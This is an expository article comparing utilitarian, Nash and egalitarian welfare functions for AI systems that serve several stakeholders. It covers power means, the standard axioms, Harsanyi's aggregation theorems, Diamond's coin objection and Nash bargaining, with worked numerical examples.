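# Utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian aggregation in multi-stakeholder AI systems

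## The decision problem and the three rules

A multi-stakeholder AI system makes decisions that affect several people or groups who want different things. Travel recommendation is a typical case. *Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) describes how travellers want suggestions that suit them, hotels and restaurants want to appear in the results, residents want fewer crowds, and the booking platform wants its commission. No ranking of destinations is best for all of them, so the system needs a rule for weighing one party's gain against another's loss. Economists call the rule a welfare function when it combines everyone's results into a single number to maximise.

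The three best-known welfare functions come from moral philosophy and economics. The utilitarian rule adds up the parties' utilities, which are numbers for how good an outcome is for each party. The Nash rule, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the parties' gains over a reference point. The egalitarian rule, or maximin, maximizes the lowest utility. Engineers now build one or another of these rules into automated decision systems. In control engineering, at least, they mostly follow industry convention when choosing a rule, according to *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

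### From options to lists of utilities

*First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) models a lender that scores each applicant's chance of repaying and approves everyone above a threshold. Each possible threshold is an option, and so is each pair of thresholds if the lender may set one per social group. An applicant's utility depends on the decision and on whether that applicant would have repaid. For instance, a wrongful rejection may do more harm to people who have nowhere else to borrow. Averaging utility within each group gives a list of numbers for each option, one per group. The lender's expected profit is not on this list because it is treated as a separate objective to trade off against fairness. Choosing whose utility goes on the list therefore comes before applying any of the three rules.

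A language model that gives everybody the same answers poses the same problem. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) treats each policy, meaning a way of choosing a reply to each prompt, as an option. A policy's utility for a party is the average reward that party gets from the replies. In the paper's small example, half the population values three possible replies at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. The replies therefore have the utility lists (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Each list adds up to 1, so the utilitarian rule ranks them equally. The Nash and egalitarian rules both choose the middle reply, which has the largest product and the largest minimum.

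The third system is physical. Hall and colleagues consider households with solar panels on a local grid that cannot carry all their output, so an operator must decide how much each household holds back. The utilitarian rule minimises the total energy held back, maximin minimises the largest individual cut, and the Nash rule, with complete shut-off as the reference point, maximises the sum of the logarithms of accepted output. (The first two descriptions assume that losing a unit of output harms every household equally.) *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) treats water distribution and traffic in the same way.

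In general there are n parties, and an option x gives them the utilities u₁(x), u₂(x), …, uₙ(x). The definitions below take these numbers as given, leaving aside the hard questions of where they come from and whether one party's 5 means the same as another's.

### What welfarism discards

All three rules compare outcomes using only the list of utilities. Welfarism is the view that this is right because an outcome matters only for how well off it leaves each party. In the 2002 textbook chapter *Cardinal Welfarism*, the economist Moulin describes the process that leads to an outcome as "devoid of ethical content" on this view. If each group gets the same utility under two lending policies, the policies are equally good under welfarism, even if only one of them asks for applicants' ethnicity.

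The usual counterexample involves rights. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on preference learning, retells a case that the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970. There is one copy of a scandalous book. The first person would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it than let the second person do so. The second person most wants the first to read it and least wants it to go unread, with reading it themselves in between. If each person's favourite outcome scores 2, the next 1 and the last 0, the utilities are (1, 2) when the first person reads the book, (0, 1) when the second does and (2, 0) when nobody does. The first outcome has the largest sum, product and minimum, so all three rules choose it. They do so even though the first person would rather not read the book, because the utilities contain no information about whose decision it was.

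Moulin responds by applying welfarism only to small allocation problems in which utility means something specific, such as the distance to a fire station or the intake of a vitamin. He grants that as a full theory of justice it wrongly ignores people's responsibility for their own welfare. A theorem that Hall and colleagues state for three or more options also supports welfarism. Suppose a rule produces a complete and consistent ranking whatever the parties' utilities are, ranks x above y whenever everyone is better off under x, ranks x and y using only the utilities under those two options, and does not overturn clear rankings when utilities change slightly. Then some function of the utilities alone reproduces the whole ranking. Anyone who wants rights to count must therefore give up one of these conditions. In the case of the book, the obvious one to give up is that x ranks above y whenever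 everyone is better off under x. Respecting both people's choices means the second person reads the book, although both would prefer that the first person read it.

### The rules in formulas

Write dᵢ for party i's utility at the reference point. The three rules choose the option that maximises, respectively:

- utilitarian: u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ
- Nash: (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ), over options that leave nobody below the reference point
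- egalitarian (maximin): min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ)

Leximin refines the egalitarian rule. It first compares the options' lowest utilities. If these tie, it compares the second-lowest, then the third-lowest, and so on until two differ.

Three parties and three options are enough to pull the rules apart. The reference point here is zero for everyone.

| Option | Utilities | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
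| A | (10, 10, 1) | **21** | 100 | 1 |
| B | (9, 5, 3) | 17 | **135** | 3 |
| C | (4, 4, 4) | 12 | 64 | **4** |

The utilitarian choice is A, the Nash choice is B, and the egalitarian choice is C, under both maximin and leximin. Moving from B to A lowers the third party's utility by 2 and raises the others' by 1 and 5, a net gain of 4. The Nash product depends on proportional changes. The same move divides the third party's utility by 3 and multiplies the others' by 1.11 and 2, so the product falls because 1.11 × 2 is less than 3. Moving from B to C lowers the first two parties' combined utility by 6 and raises the lowest utility by 1. Under maximin, only the rise in the lowest utility counts.

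Some papers divide the sum by n or take the nth root of the product. This changes the numbers but never the choice.

*Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) points out that if one person's utility is zero, the product and the minimum are both zero, whatever everyone else has. It keeps the sum because it concerns differential privacy, a technique for limiting how much any one person's data can affect a result, and an objective that one person can reduce to zero suits that technique badly. *GTAlign* (2025), a method for training language-model assistants, treats the fall to zero as an advantage. Its objective is the square root of the product of the user's welfare and the model's welfare, partly because that figure falls to zero if training neglects either side.

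### One family with one parameter

The three rules belong to a single family, the power means. For positive utilities and a parameter p other than zero,

M_p(u) = ((u₁^p + u₂^p + … + uₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, so it ranks options as the sum does. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of the product. As p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. For the three options above:

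| p | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (utilitarian) | 7.00 | 5.67 | 4.00 | A |
| 0 (Nash) | 4.64 | 5.13 | 4.00 | B |
| −1 | 2.50 | 4.66 | 4.00 | B |
| −5 | 1.25 | 3.68 | 4.00 | C |
| towards −∞ (egalitarian) | 1.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | C |

In this example, the choice switches from A to B near p = 0.22 and from B to C near p = −3.1. Other utilities would give different switching points.

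The parameter p sets how much a gain to one party counts against a loss to another. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) gives a formula that can be written in terms of p: a small gain to a party at utility uᵢ makes up for a loss (uⱼ/uᵢ)^(1−p) times as large to a better-off party at uⱼ. If one party has utility 10 and another has utility 1, a unit for the worse-off party is worth one unit of the better-off party's utility at p = 1, ten at p = 0 and a hundred at p = −1. Above p = 1, the preference reverses and the rule favors concentrating utility. As p grows without limit, only the best-off party counts. In *Optimal Voting*, Armstrong and Mattei (2026) use the whole family to look for good voting rules. They include that extreme mainly for completeness and say that it largely represents unfairness.

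Notation differs between papers. Zhong and colleagues write α for p, and GTAlign writes ρ. In the literature on "α-fairness", which developed around communication networks, α increases as the exponent decreases. *Enabling Long-term Fairness in Dynamic Resource Allocation* (2022) uses the exponent 1 − α, so α = 0 is the sum, α = 1 is Nash, and large α approaches maximin. A paper that sets α = 1 may therefore be utilitarian or Nash, depending on its convention. Hall and colleagues use γ for a different family of rules, a weighted mix of the average and the worst-off party. Setting γ = 0 gives the utilitarian rule and γ = 1 gives maximin, but no value in between gives Nash.

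Machine learning usually minimises losses, which adds another reversal. Cousins (2021) develops the corresponding theory for harms in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*. In that theory, the fair values of p are 1 and above, and a large p protects the worst-off group. Negating a loss and treating it as a utility gives an equivalent problem only for the sum and the worst case.

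Papers also use the names differently. Gupta and colleagues call the minimum "Rawlsian", after the philosopher John Rawls, and use "egalitarian" for minimizing the sum of the gaps between groups' utilities. On a German credit data set, lending policies with separate thresholds per group could nearly maximize the Rawlsian measure while the lender kept about 98% of its maximum utility, but closing the gaps completely left it with less than 75%. In the Stanford chapter, a "social welfare function" is computed from people's rankings of the options, without utilities. Nash learning from human feedback, a way of training language models, is based on Nash's idea of equilibrium in a game and is unrelated to the product of utilities.

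### The basic axioms

Arguments for one rule over another often run through axioms, conditions that any acceptable ranking of options should meet.

The weak Pareto principle requires x to rank above y if every party is better off under x. All the rules here satisfy it, but many measures of inequality do not. Hall and colleagues show this with two parties who bear costs of (1, 2) in one outcome and (3, 3) in another. The Gini index, the most common such measure, ranks the second outcome higher because it is perfectly equal, although both parties bear higher costs. The strict Pareto principle also requires x to rank above y if at least one party gains and none loses. Maximin violates it, as adding an option D = (6, 5, 4) to the example shows. D is better than C for two parties and no worse for the third, but maximin ranks them equally because both have a minimum of 4. Leximin then compares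 the second-lowest utilities, 5 for D and 4 for C, and ranks D higher.

Anonymity means that swapping the parties' names doesn't change how good an outcome is, so (10, 10, 1) and (1, 10, 10) are equally good. All three rules satisfy it when they weight the parties equally. A designer may drop it, for example to let a group's weight grow with its membership. If a group of a million and a group of a hundred each count once, the rule is anonymous between groups but far from anonymous between people.

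Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the ranking of x and y to depend only on utilities in x and y. Hall and colleagues show that a seemingly harmless rescaling can violate it. Suppose x costs two parties (2, 4), y costs them (4, 2), and z costs them (3, 3). A designer divides each party's costs by their range across the options and then adds them, which leaves x and y tied. If the costs of z change to (1, 8), the ranges change too, and x now ranks above y even though the costs of x and y are the same as before. The Nash rule satisfies independence as long as its reference point stays fixed, but can violate it if the reference point depends on the options, as "the worst option available" does.

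Separability, which Moulin calls independence of unconcerned agents, requires that a party who gets the same utility from both options not affect the choice between them. Maximin fails this too. Suppose the first two parties face a choice between (9, 5) and (4, 4). If a third party gets 6 either way, maximin favours (9, 5), but if the third party gets 1 either way, it is indifferent. Moulin defends the axiom on practical grounds, because without it a designer has to settle exactly who belongs to the affected population before comparing any two options. Someone who cares about inequality across society as a whole could reasonably reject it, since on that view it matters how well off the unaffected parties are.

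The Pigou–Dalton transfer principle, a fairness condition, requires that welfare not fall when utility moves from a better-off party to a worse-off one, keeping the total the same and narrowing the gap. In A, moving 2 from the second party to the third yields (10, 8, 3), which leaves the sum at 21 and raises the product from 100 to 240. Power means with p below 1 always increase after such a transfer between parties with positive utilities, whereas the sum and the minimum satisfy the principle only weakly, as *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) notes. The sum never changes, and the minimum does not change when the transfer leaves out the worst-off party.

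The last condition is independence of a common scale: multiplying everybody's utilities by the same positive number should not change the ranking. If utilities are sums of money, for example, the ranking should be the same in cents as in dollars. All the rules meet this condition, but not all of them preserve the ranking when only one party's utilities are multiplied.

| Axiom | Sum | Product | Maximin | Leximin |
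|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak Pareto | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Strict Pareto | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Anonymity | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | yes | with a fixed reference point | yes | yes |
| Separability | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Pigou–Dalton | weakly | strictly | weakly | strictly |
| Common scale | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Continuity | yes | yes | yes | no |

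The entries for the product assume that every party's gain is positive. If one party's gain is zero under every option, the product is always zero, so all options tie and both strict Pareto and separability fail.

### From the axioms to the power mean

Moulin derives the family in three steps. First, if a ranking is anonymous, continuous, strictly Pareto and separable, and there are at least three parties, then it ranks outcomes by the sum g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ), where g is an increasing function that is the same for everyone. Second, the ranking must not depend on the common scale, so it must stay the same when every utility is multiplied by the same positive number. The only functions g that satisfy this are the positive powers z^p, the logarithm, and the negated negative powers −z^(−q). The logarithm gives the Nash rule, because adding the logarithms of utilities ranks outcomes the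 same way as multiplying the utilities. Third, the transfer principle requires that g not get steeper as utility rises, which rules out every power above 1.

The remaining rankings are the power-mean rankings with p ≤ 1. Cousins adds two conditions, that doubling all utilities doubles welfare and that a population in which everyone has utility 1 has welfare 1. These fix the formula for each p as well as the ranking. For anyone who accepts the axioms, the disagreement between utilitarian and Nash aggregation is therefore about the value of p, which the axioms do not determine.

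This result excludes both egalitarian rules. Maximin lacks separability and strict Pareto. Leximin has both but is not continuous. It ranks D (4, 10, 10) above C (4, 4, 4), but if the first party's utility in D drops to 3.999, the ranking reverses, even though each of the other parties then loses 6. Moulin notes that no welfare function can represent leximin. The power means can approximate its ranking, however. As p falls, the power means of C and D both approach their minimum, 4, so maximin ties them. But D stays ahead at every finite p, with 4.09 against 4.00 at p = −50, so the ranking tends to leximin even though the values tend to the minimum. A program that has to maximise a single function can therefore get close to leximin with a large negative p. To get it exactly, the program must maximise the lowest utility first, hold that fixed, then maximise the next lowest, and so on.

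## The case for adding up utilities

Moulin's axioms do not fix the value of p. The economist John Harsanyi gave three arguments for setting it to 1. Two of them involve chance, and the third is a theorem about separability that uses no probabilities. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) points out that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took adding up utilities for granted.

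### Utilities from choices between lotteries

The two arguments from chance use utilities as defined in expected utility theory. Suppose a traveller likes Lisbon best, Vienna second and Oslo least, and we assign Lisbon a utility of 1 and Oslo a utility of 0. If the traveller is indifferent between Vienna for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of Lisbon and a 30% chance of Oslo, then Vienna has a utility of 0.7. A lottery's utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

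Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that such numbers exist for anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms. The preferences must rank every pair of lotteries, contain no cycles (such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A), and not change abruptly when probabilities change slightly. The fourth axiom, independence, says that adding the same chance of a third outcome to two lotteries doesn't change which one the person prefers. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as in temperature scales, so 10, 24 and 30 would describe the traveller as well as 0, 0.7 and 1.

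### An equal chance of being anyone

The first argument dates from Harsanyi's *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953). He later illustrated it with a millionaire who prefers capitalism because it has made him rich. That is a personal preference. It would be a moral judgement, according to Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, if the man chose between capitalism and socialism as though he had an equal chance of occupying every social position under either. A rational person in that situation maximises expected utility, which for n positions is

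W = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

Someone with an equal chance of being each of the three parties in the earlier example would follow the utilitarian rule and pick option A, which has the highest average utility.

Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, state the three premises precisely: the observer obeys the four axioms; society ranks options as the observer would with an equal chance of being anyone; and an observer who is certain to be a particular person, with that person's tastes, ranks options as that person does. Critics have attacked all three. Rawls used a similar thought experiment but rejected using probabilities in it, which led him to maximin. Others doubt that anyone can give up all their own tastes and still be the one judging. Harsanyi answers that people do something like this whenever they decide which family member most needs the last of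 the food, and that they have to decide somehow, even if they do it badly.

### The aggregation theorem

The second argument needs no imaginary observer. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived a weighted sum from three premises:

- Each person's preferences between lotteries obey the axioms of expected utility theory.
- Society's preferences obey them too.
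- Society respects unanimity. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. If someone prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, society prefers the first.

The conclusion is that society's utility for any lottery equals a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ plus a constant, with every weight aᵢ positive. (The 1955 version assumed only the indifference half of the third premise, which allows negative weights.)

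Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof for two people that needs almost no mathematics. Suppose Ann's and Bob's utilities both run from 0 to 1. Let W(a, b) be society's utility when Ann gets a and Bob gets b, with W(0, 0) = 0.

1. Compare an even chance of (a, b) or (0, 0) with an even chance of (a, 0) or (0, b). Ann expects a/2 from each lottery and Bob expects b/2, so both are indifferent and society must be too. Society also values a lottery at the average of its outcomes. It follows that W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b).
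2. Ann is indifferent between (a, 0) for certain and a lottery that gives (1, 0) with probability a and (0, 0) otherwise. Bob gets 0 in every case. Society must therefore be indifferent, so W(a, 0) = a × W(1, 0). In the same way, W(0, b) = b × W(0, 1).
3. Together these give W(a, b) = a × W(1, 0) + b × W(0, 1), a sum with fixed weights.

The product fails at the first step. If a and b are both 1, the product of the two utilities is 1 half the time under the first lottery and always 0 under the second. A society that maximises the expected product therefore prefers the first lottery, although neither Ann nor Bob does.

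The proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur together with any outcome for Bob. Harsanyi relied on this assumption for decades before stating it in 1992. Later proofs do not need it, but without it the weights may not be unique.

### Which weights, and whose probabilities

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* compares its conclusion to an election in which everyone votes but some votes count more. In the three-option example, equal weights select A, weights of 1, 1 and 4 select B, and weights of 1, 1 and 7 select C. A designer who accepts all three premises could therefore defend any of the three options. The theorem does rule out weights that change with the outcome, such as extra weight for whoever is worst off.

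Harsanyi got equal weights by adding a fourth axiom, that society's utility treats all individual utilities symmetrically. This axiom is meaningful only if the individual scales are already comparable, because multiplying Ann's utilities by ten cuts her weight to a tenth without changing anyone's preferences. Mongin and Pivato object that Harsanyi sometimes chose scales that made the weights equal, which nothing in the theorem justifies. Under Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's better-motivated condition, two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in which person has which level of well-being. Combined with the theorem, this condition puts everyone on one scale with equal weights, but it presupposes that levels of well-being can be compared between people.

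The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose Ann thinks rain is 60% likely and Bob thinks it is 40% likely. Under a bet, Ann gains 10 and Bob loses 11 if it rains, and Bob gains 10 and Ann loses 11 if it stays dry. Each expects to gain 1.6, so both favour the bet, but it lowers the total by 1 whatever the weather. Mongin proved in 1995 that whenever two people differ in both their utilities and their probabilities, society cannot both respect unanimity and obey expected utility theory. Mongin and Pivato call such agreement spurious unanimity, since the two people support the same bet for incompatible reasons. A system that uses a single set of forecasts for everybody avoids the conflict but overrides some people's beliefs about what is good for them.

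### Do these utilities measure welfare?

Amartya Sen and John Weymark accepted Harsanyi's theorem but denied that it supports utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to add up well-being, and the numbers the theorem adds up represent choices between lotteries, which may not measure well-being. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being, which makes them cautious about risking it. Compare two people who each have a well-being of 5 with two people who have 10 and 0. Total well-being is 10 in both cases, but total utility is 4.47 in the first and 3.16 in the second, so the theorem's sum favours the equal distribution.

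This sum ranks outcomes the same way as the power mean of well-being with p = ½. If utility is the logarithm of well-being, adding utilities is the same as multiplying well-being, and Harsanyi's theorem becomes an argument for the Nash rule. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk say the theorem ties the right attitude toward inequality to the right attitude toward risk. It yields utilitarianism about well-being only if an even chance of doubling one's well-being or losing all of it is exactly as good as keeping what one has. They concede that this condition looks implausible at first.

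Harsanyi replied that people's attitudes to risk reveal how much they care about an outcome. Someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 must value the prize at least a thousand times as much as the stake, though it is only 200 times as much money. They may need a deposit for a car. Likewise, someone who risks their life to escape a government that bars them from university must care enormously about education, and Harsanyi thought this was a good reason to give their education high priority.

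Greaves offers a different defence in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. She argues that "well-being" had no definite unit before decision theory, whereas Sen and Weymark assume it had one that utility might fail to match. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk take from her work a comparison with calling one box "twice the size" of another, which could refer to side length, surface area or volume. Ordinary usage doesn't settle which. On this view, Harsanyi picked one reasonable unit, and the dispute is about the meaning of a word. Mongin and Pivato take a middle position, holding that Sen's argument shows these utilities might not measure welfare, but that some critics wrongly conclude they cannot.

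Greaves's defence seems right, but it applies only to systems whose utilities come from choices under risk. In the solar household example, an operator who minimises the total energy held back is adding up kilowatt-hours. If a household would rather lose 5 units for certain than face an even chance of losing 10 or nothing, its utility is not proportional to energy. Harsanyi's theorem then supports adding up the households' utilities instead, which will spread the cuts more evenly.

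### Diamond's coin

The economist Peter Diamond attacked the second premise in 1967. Suppose Ann and Bob both want an indivisible good that is worth 1 to whoever gets it. Giving it to Ann and tossing a coin for it both yield a total of 1, so the utilitarian rule ranks the two options equally. Diamond thought the coin toss plainly better, because it gives Bob a "fair shake". The economist Mark Machina later described a mother who has one present for two children and would rather draw lots than pick a child herself.

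The mother's preference conflicts with independence, which implies that if giving the present to either child is equally good, a lottery between the two is exactly as good as either. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, describes a common defence of the axioms, that people who break them make plainly bad choices when decisions come in several stages. Suppose the coin has landed in favour of Ann. Handing over the present now looks just like giving it to her outright, which the mother thought worse than tossing a coin, so she should toss again, and keep tossing. To stop, she has to take into account the toss that has already happened. Most people think about lotteries this way, but it makes the value of an option depend on its history as well as on what can still happen.

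Harsanyi first replied that society should meet ordinary standards of rationality. Sen answered that this begs the question, since the example is meant to test those standards. Harsanyi also replied that Ann and Bob have already been through "the great lottery of life", in which the impartial observer had an equal chance of being either of them, so the coin adds nothing. Grant, Kajii and colleagues reject a step this argument needs, which is treating a chance of being a different person as equivalent to a chance of a different outcome. They show that an observer who must treat the two as equivalent has to ignore both fairness and differences in people's attitudes to risk. Their objection seems strong, because a coin toss would give Bob a real chance that the observer's imagined lottery never gave him.

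### Before or after chance

Diamond's example also raises the question of when a system should apply a welfare function. It can apply the function to each party's expected utility, before chance is resolved, or apply it to the resulting utilities and then take the expected value. The order makes no difference for the sum, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, but it can reverse the choice between options for the product and the minimum. In the table below, a coin toss decides between two outcomes. Mongin and Pivato take options E and F from Adler and Sanchirico and add G and H themselves.

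| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected sum | Product, before / after | Minimum, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift to Ann | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Coin toss | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.25 / 0 | 0.5 / 0 |
| E | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | 4 | 3 / 3 | 1 / 1 |
| F | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | 4 | 4 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| G | (9, 81) | (81, 9) | 90 | 2025 / 729 | 45 / 9 |
| H | (25, 64) | (64, 25) | 89 | 1980 / 1600 | 44.5 / 25 |

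When applied before chance, the Nash rule and maximin both rank the coin toss above the gift, which matches Diamond's intuition. But they also rank F above E, although E leads to a better result by the same rule whichever way the coin lands. This violates statewise dominance, the principle that an option with a better result in every possible case is better. When applied after chance, both rules rank E above F, but they also rank H above G, even though Ann and Bob each expect 45 from G and only 44.5 from H. This violates the principle that an option is better if everyone prefers it. Both principles are hard to reject, and only the sum satisfies both.

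Some advocates of maximising a product of utilities accept the first drawback. *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*, an online essay, rejects the independence axiom because maximising a product of expected utilities can mean strictly preferring a lottery to every certain outcome. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* describes this as bargaining over a policy, meaning a probability distribution over actions, instead of over a single action.

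The problem arises naturally with language models because they can answer the same prompt in different ways. In Zhong and colleagues' example of three replies, a model that produces the first and third equally often gives each half of the population an average utility of ½, the same as a model that always produces the middle reply. The Nash rule ranks these two policies equally when applied to averages, but it ranks the middle reply far above the other two when applied to individual replies. If the same people use the model thousands of times, the averages describe what they get, so applying the rule to averages makes sense. When a decision is made only once, such as who receives an organ, the person who loses has no later rounds to make up for it.

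As a compromise, the economist Marc Fleurbaey proposed finding, for each way chance might turn out, the level that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then taking the expected value of that level. For a power mean this level is the power mean itself, so the Nash version uses the geometric mean. The product, its root and the sum of logarithms all rank certain outcomes the same way, but they can rank gambles differently. Suppose two people will both get 1 or both get 7, with equal probability. Each expects 4, so both would prefer a certain 4.5 to the gamble, and the gamble to a certain 3. But the expected product is higher for the gamble than for the certain 4.5 (25 against 20.25), and the expected sum of logarithms is higher for the certain 3 than for the gamble. The expected geometric mean ranks both pairs as the two people do. Fleurbaey's criterion respects unanimity when everyone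 faces the same risk or nobody faces any, and it satisfies statewise dominance. However, it still ranks H above G and is still indifferent about Diamond's coin.

### The practical case

Engineers have simpler reasons for adding. A sum splits into one term per person, so a developer can estimate average utility from a random sample of users and improve it step by step. Maximin requires a reliable estimate for every group, including those that hardly appear in the sample. The Nash rule's sum of logarithms also splits, but the weight on each party's utility depends on that party's current average, which the system must track. The advantage of adding shrinks when all the utilities are known, because standard solvers can handle the sum and the minimum as linear programs and the Nash rule as a concave problem that is only slightly harder.

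Sums also tolerate small errors. In the three-option example, A's total exceeds B's by 4, so errors adding up to less than 4 can't reverse that comparison. The Nash rule ranks B above A, but that ranking reverses if the third party's utility in A is 1.36 instead of 1, because small utilities have a large effect on a product. Maximin ranks C above B by a margin of 1, so a slightly larger error in one of C's numbers can reverse it. However, sums have no protection against mistakes about a party's whole scale.

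*When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) shows how simple a linear objective can be and what drawbacks it can have. The paper models an assistant that has to guess a user's preferences on n features, such as the style of an email. Users fall into two clusters with opposite tastes, and each user departs from the cluster's taste on any feature with probability p (not the power-mean parameter). The assistant may first ask about k of the features. A user's utility is n minus the total number of questions and wrong guesses. Because utility is linear, the assistant has a simple best strategy after any questions, which is to work out the user's likely cluster and guess the most likely value for each remaining feature.

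Suppose the model has ten features, 80% of users belong to the majority cluster, and each user has a 10% chance of departing from their cluster's taste on each feature. If the assistant asks nothing, it guesses the majority taste every time. Majority users then have an expected utility of 9 and minority users 1, for an average of 7.40. If it asks one question, it can usually tell the clusters apart, and users in both expect 7.38. Asking more questions gives a lower average. The utilitarian rule therefore favours asking nothing, by a margin of 0.02, although a single question would raise the minority's expected utility more than sevenfold. Park and colleagues find that, in general, a designer averse to inequality should have the assistant ask more questions.

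### Large losses to a few

Adding up utilities sets no fixed limit on how much one person can lose for the benefit of others. A gain of 0.001 for each of a million users outweighs a loss of 900 for one of them, and with a billion users the same gain would outweigh a loss of 900,000. This is an old objection to utilitarianism, and it applies especially to systems that make small adjustments for very large populations.

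The standard reply is diminishing marginal utility, the idea that an extra unit of something usually matters less to people who already have a lot of it. *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, a critical history, recounts how Edgeworth and Pigou used this idea to argue that taxing the rich to pay the poor raises total utility. The reply can also work for the assistant. If a user's utility is the square root of the score above, so that the first few correct guesses matter most, asking one question gives an average utility of 2.63 and asking nothing gives 2.55, so the utilitarian rule now favours asking.

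But the reply depends on the size of the minority. If the minority makes up 5% of users instead of 20%, asking nothing wins again even with the square root. The reply also assumes that people get similar utility from the same resources. Suppose Ann gets a utility of √x from x units of a resource, Bob gets 2√x, and there are ten units to divide. The sum is largest when Ann gets 2 and Bob gets 8, so the person who benefits less from a given amount also receives less. Marginal utility doesn't always diminish, either. The buyer of the lottery ticket who needs a deposit for a car values the last few dollars of the deposit more than the first few. Lionel Robbins objected in the 1930s that the argument for taxing the rich compares different people's utilities, which he thought required an ethical judgement.

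More fundamentally, diminishing marginal utility applies to money, energy or correct guesses, and utilities already take it into account. If taking 900 units of utility from one person to give a million others 0.001 each still seems wrong, appealing to diminishing marginal utility can't answer the objection. Harsanyi's own answer was to apply the sum to general rules instead of single acts. He argued that a society is better off when its members can count on their rights, so the best rules forbid violating those rights for small gains in total utility, except in extreme emergencies. For an automated system, this would mean maximising the sum within fixed limits on what it may do to anyone. How much protection people get would then depend on whether those limits raise the total, and limits that protect a very small group might not.

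## The case for multiplying gains

The Nash rule, unlike the sum, needs no common unit of utility. Each further equal loss to the same person also lowers the product by a larger proportion. The argument for the rule was first developed for bargaining between two people.

### Nash's bargaining problem

Suppose two people can cooperate in several ways that would benefit both, but they disagree about which is best. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked how much each should expect to gain. The feasible set in his model contains every pair of utilities the two can reach together. Because they may use lotteries, the set also contains the straight line between any two of its points. The disagreement point is what they get if they don't cooperate. Utilities come from choices between lotteries, as in Harsanyi's arguments. Nash sets both people's utilities to zero at the disagreement point.

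He then requires four things of a solution:

- Efficiency: no other feasible point is better for both people.
- Symmetry: if swapping the two people leaves the feasible set unchanged, they get equal utility.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number doesn't change the agreement.
- Contraction: if options disappear but the agreed one remains available, it is still the agreement.

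(Bargaining theorists call the last condition independence of irrelevant alternatives, although it differs from the axiom of that name above.)

Only the point with the largest product of gains meets all four conditions. The proof is short:

1. Find that point and rescale both people's utilities so that it becomes (1, 1). Scale invariance permits this.
2. No feasible point now has a sum above 2. If one did, moving a little way towards it from (1, 1) would raise the product above 1.
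3. The feasible set therefore fits inside a large symmetric square with one side along the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. If the whole square were feasible, efficiency and symmetry would select (1, 1).
4. Shrinking the square back to the real feasible set leaves (1, 1) available, so by the contraction condition it is the solution.

In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter a few possessions. Under Nash's solution, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife, so Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. If we treat their utility scales as directly comparable, this total of 17 is just below the maximum of 18. One way to reach 18 is for Bill to give only the book for the same three items, but then Bill gets the entire gain and Jack gets nothing. Maximin would use a lottery to give each an expected gain of 6.75.

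Nash's theorem does not need the efficiency condition. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that it is enough to require that both people gain from the agreement. The contraction condition is more controversial. Suppose two people divide a prize worth 1 and get ½ each. If it turns out that the second person cannot use more than ½, the contraction condition keeps the split at ½ each, even though the first person could still use the whole prize. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced Nash's axioms with a different set of four, which also has a unique solution. That solution gives both people the same fraction of the most they could get, so here they get ⅔ and ⅓. Nash's theorem is therefore only as persuasive as the contraction condition, which some reasonable people reject.

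### From a bargain to a welfare function

A bargaining solution picks one point from a set, whereas a welfare function has to rank all outcomes for any number of people. The economists Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura moved from bargaining to a welfare function in *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (1979). They replaced the disagreement point with an "origin", an outcome that is among the worst imaginable for everyone. Their axioms lead to ranking outcomes by the sum of the logarithms of people's gains over the origin, which gives the same order as ranking them by the product of those gains.

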